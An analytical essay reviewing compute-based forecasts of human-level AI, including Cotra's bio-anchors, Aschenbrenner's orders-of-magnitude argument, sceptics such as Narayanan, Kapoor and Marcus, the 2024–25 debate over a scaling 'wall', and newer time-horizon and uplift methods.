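Correcting the efficiency input removes most of the delay, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. But Cotra's growth rate for physical compute after 2025, about 1.9-fold a year, also looks too low, since compute rose about threefold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The threefold figure for efficiency is disputed. With Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold, and physical compute growing 3.6-fold, the year in the last row would be 2035.

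In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox corrected Davidson's model in 2025 using growth rates measured by Epoch AI, which moved the date to 2030.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had started with a higher efficiency figure, social pressure to reach a reasonable-sounding date might have led her to adjust something else. Alexander answers that Cotra had few other studies to choose from. The commenter points out that when Cotra shortened her median to about 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply a higher efficiency figure. The revision shows that the model had room for shorter timelines, but it isn't evidence of why Cotra chose the original inputs.

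Some critics at the time identified real weaknesses. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two inputs. He mainly blamed Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, and mentioned efficiency only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, objected that Cotra had used single values where she should have used ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, since reasoning models are too small a change to count, but Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines.

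The lifetime anchor has now had a partial test. If training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP and methods have become at least twice as efficient each year since 2020, its effective compute is at least about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is above that anchor's median. Astra has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight because it seemed too low, and so far that judgement looks right.

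### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast in June 2024 that starts from existing models rather than brains. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he divides progress into three parts. He estimates that the first two, physical compute and efficiency, each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. The third is "unhobbling", his word for changes such as tools and step-by-step reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has.

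Leopold Aschenbrenner inferred capability from compute by analogy. He argued that GPT-2 wrote like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student, so another equal increase in effective compute should bring a similar jump in capability. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the parts of the decomposition multiply, so their errors compound. If physical compute and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, the total increase over four years is 10,000-fold. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is about 100,000-fold. To reach it with his best guess for efficiency, developers would need the larger of his two scenarios for physical compute, a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

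His projection for physical compute has held up well overall. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year implies a 56-fold rise in the three and a half years after GPT-4, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 50-fold. Growth within that period was much less regular. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the trend implied about 16 times GPT-4's compute, but most leading models had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

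Unhobbling also happened, mainly through reinforcement learning and agents, and kept capabilities rising while training compute lagged. The efficiency part of the forecast can't be scored because estimates of the true rate differ widely.

The deadline for the prediction about AI researchers is still a year away. METR's tentative estimate that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic is strong evidence for the prediction. But a model can greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace one, and Aschenbrenner's wording is loose enough to cover both. The comparison with schoolchildren doesn't resolve this, because there is no scale on which the step from preschool to high school equals the step from high school to research.

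Other forecasts from 2024 covered only what was physically and financially possible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's without government money. That August, Epoch AI examined limits from electric power, chip production, training data and delays in moving data around a very large cluster. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest limits.

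To reach the level of compute Epoch AI projected, developers would have to increase compute roughly 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level. The largest data centers have been growing at close to that rate, so the projection is still realistic. The study didn't forecast what such a model could do, or whether anyone would want to pay for it.

### Forecasts that scaling would run out

Also in June 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made one of the most careful cases against extrapolation. They thought there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, based on the supply of text, the price of models and the history of other technologies.

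They argued that companies were already using all the readily available sources of text. YouTube, for example, has 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it has little usable speech, and they estimated that it would yield far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for Llama 3. They also doubted that developers could use machine-written text to increase the volume of training data rather than to fill specific gaps.

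They noticed that each company's most expensive model was no longer its best. GPT-4o was at least as good as GPT-4 at a quarter of the price, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price. They inferred that models were getting smaller because customers cared more about cost than about new abilities. They expected training compute to keep rising, since a small model needs more training to match the performance of a larger one.

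They compared this with processor clock speeds in the 2000s and airliner speeds in the 1970s. Both had risen for decades and then stopped, largely because manufacturers decided that going faster was no longer worth the cost. Nothing in the earlier trends had indicated that they would stop.

The forecast about size held for about a year and a half. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Narayanan and Kapoor were too pessimistic about data, at least in the short run, since Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion tokens the following year. Loss and benchmark scores also improved greatly by 2026, partly because of larger training runs, so the suggestion that scaling might be "already done" turned out to be wrong.

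Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim was that scaling alone had "virtually no chance" of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. Developers have never relied on scaling alone. They have also changed data, training methods and the use of inference compute as they scaled, so both sides can explain almost any outcome. A sceptic can credit the progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, and an optimist can reply that reinforcement learning is another way to use compute.

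Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Nautilus* in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He correctly pointed out that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words rather than whether it understands them, and he said that such regularities can end. He expected reliable AI to need explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. His forecast that progress would stall failed within about a year, when GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3 on exams, programming and much else.

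Marcus's forecast for 2024 was more specific and much more accurate. In March of that year, he predicted that by the end of the year seven to ten models would be about as good as GPT-4. He also expected price wars, no huge advance in the form of a GPT-5, and no robust solution to hallucinations, the confident false statements that models produce. Most of that happened. But he did not anticipate the importance of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September and which soon improved at mathematics and programming much faster than earlier models had.

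### GPT-4.5 and the reports of a wall

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the largest new models were disappointing their developers. *The Information* reported that one of them, which OpenAI called Orion internally, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that "there is no wall".

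OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's researchers had set out to make it ten times as good as GPT-4, meaning ten times the effective compute. Many people outside the company expected more, an advance as large as GPT-4 had been. Altman warned that it was "a giant, expensive model" and wouldn't do especially well on benchmarks. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

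Many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI told the newsletter that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. Some users preferred GPT-4.5's writing and broader knowledge, but few needed them enough to pay its price.

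OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, saying that a new model, GPT-4.1, was as good or better at many important tasks and much cheaper and faster. The withdrawal doesn't show that the larger pretraining run failed to improve the base model, and GPT-4.5 in fact had a lower loss than models released around the same time.

The shortage of chips mattered too. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Continuing the hundredfold increase in training compute between GPT generations would have required a run of 10^27 FLOP. That run would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. It would have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

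Transformer also quotes You's longer-term arithmetic. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, as capacity would need to grow nearly fivefold each year. Some people had therefore interpreted delays in building data centers as a limit of the technology.

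Developers had reason to put off larger pretraining runs while reinforcement learning could still improve models with less compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was more pessimistic about pretraining. It argued that GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better base model, which suggested that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. That was a reasonable inference about OpenAI's priorities in 2025, but weaker evidence about what a larger pretraining run would achieve, because the company might have made the same choice for lack of time and chips.

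The models of 2026 were a better test. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a much lower loss than GPT-4.5 and scored 39 points higher on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. You's forecast that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027 was slightly too cautious if the *New York Times* estimate is right, though that estimate may include post-training.

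These models were trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used for o1 and o3 but not for the version of GPT-4.5 it sold. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge. The benefit of a better base model may therefore be much larger after good post-training than before it, as the experiments with small chess models also suggest.

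None of this isolates the effect of size. OpenAI also improved its data and training methods, and most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, probably less than GPT-4.5 did. The larger runs show that pretraining could still contribute to much better models, but not that a developer had to train at that scale to get them.

### Three meanings of "scaling is over"

Much of the argument about a wall came from using one phrase for three claims, which need different evidence:

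| Claim | Late 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss has stopped falling | Nearly true of OpenAI's released models, apart from GPT-4.5 | False, since loss fell faster at both OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Larger models no longer pay for themselves | Largely true, as GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5 run suggest | Probably false for the most expensive models, though many good models used modest compute |
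| AI progress has stopped | False, since capability scores rose faster than before | False |

The November 2024 reports were mainly about how much developers gained from larger pretraining runs, so they bear on the claim about cost. In December, OpenAI announced o3, which made large gains in mathematics, programming and science, so readers who had taken the reports to mean that AI had stopped improving were wrong.

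People who dismissed the reports often made the opposite mistake. Better scores from o3 showed that progress was continuing, but they weren't evidence that scaling up pretraining still worked, because o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Similarly, OpenAI's loss figures from 2026 refute the claim that loss has stopped falling, but they don't show that the largest models earn back what they cost. Showing that would require each model's revenue and running costs, which the companies don't publish.

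### Errors that recur

Sceptics have repeatedly assumed that a limit on one input would limit progress as a whole. In 2018 they pointed to the growth of compute, and in 2024 to text and pretraining. Both concerns had a sound basis, but developers found other ways to improve their models, including better data, more efficient training and longer reasoning. A forecaster who expects progress to stop needs a reason to think these substitutes will run out too.

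Sceptics have also mistaken business decisions for technical limits. Narayanan and Kapoor were careful to say that the end of scaling would ultimately be a business decision and hard to predict. But companies can reverse such a decision within a year, when new data centers open, whereas airliners have stayed slow for half a century.

Optimists have often assumed that temporary growth rates would last. Training compute could grow tenfold a year before 2018 because developers started with a few chips and could add more. The hundredfold increases from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 led many people to expect another with GPT-5. Reinforcement learning compute then grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, again from a small base.

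The other common mistake in these forecasts is to assume we know how effective compute translates into human abilities. A forecaster can get the orders of magnitude right and still be wrong about which jobs a model can do. Cotra's anchors ranged over 13 orders of magnitude because this relationship is uncertain, and Aschenbrenner's use of school grades to describe models obscures the same uncertainty.

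Uncertainty about a forecast also means that AI could arrive earlier than predicted, as well as later. Alexander criticises people who saw that Cotra's forecast might be wrong and felt free to ignore it, as if any error would make AI arrive later. The errors in Cotra's forecast probably made its dates too late.

### How forecasters use compute now

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces compute-based forecasts of human-level AI to Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. The method gave dates up to 30 years apart, largely because the forecasters chose different inputs.

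The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still projects effective compute, but it uses the performance of current AI models to estimate how much is needed. Its main milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 version of the group's forecasting model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The group estimated the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and the effective compute required to reach it.

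Nobody knows the right horizon, which is the weak point of this approach. In 2026 the group added two other ways to set the target, one based on company revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. One of the modellers put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

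These inputs are still partly guesses, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But forecasters can check them every few months, which they could never do for the computation done by evolution. They now use compute mainly to adjust the trend. If data centers grow more slowly, the full model predicts slower gains in capability and a later date.

Other forecasters extrapolate the time horizon directly rather than deriving it from compute. In 2025 Redwood Research calculated that if the horizon doubled every 170 days, it would be about four years before models could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, used a doubling time of five months from a starting point of about six hours. Twelve doublings in five years would multiply the horizon by 4,096, to about 12 years of full-time work.

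Both calculations assume that the causes of the trend will continue, and growth in compute is a major one. Redwood Research was wary of its own four-year extrapolation partly because it expected compute growth to slow towards the end of the period. A commenter replying to Alexander worried that a collapse in investment could stop the construction of new chip factories and leave the industry adding about the same amount of compute each year. Alexander thought that Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centers and carry on after a delay of perhaps a year or two.
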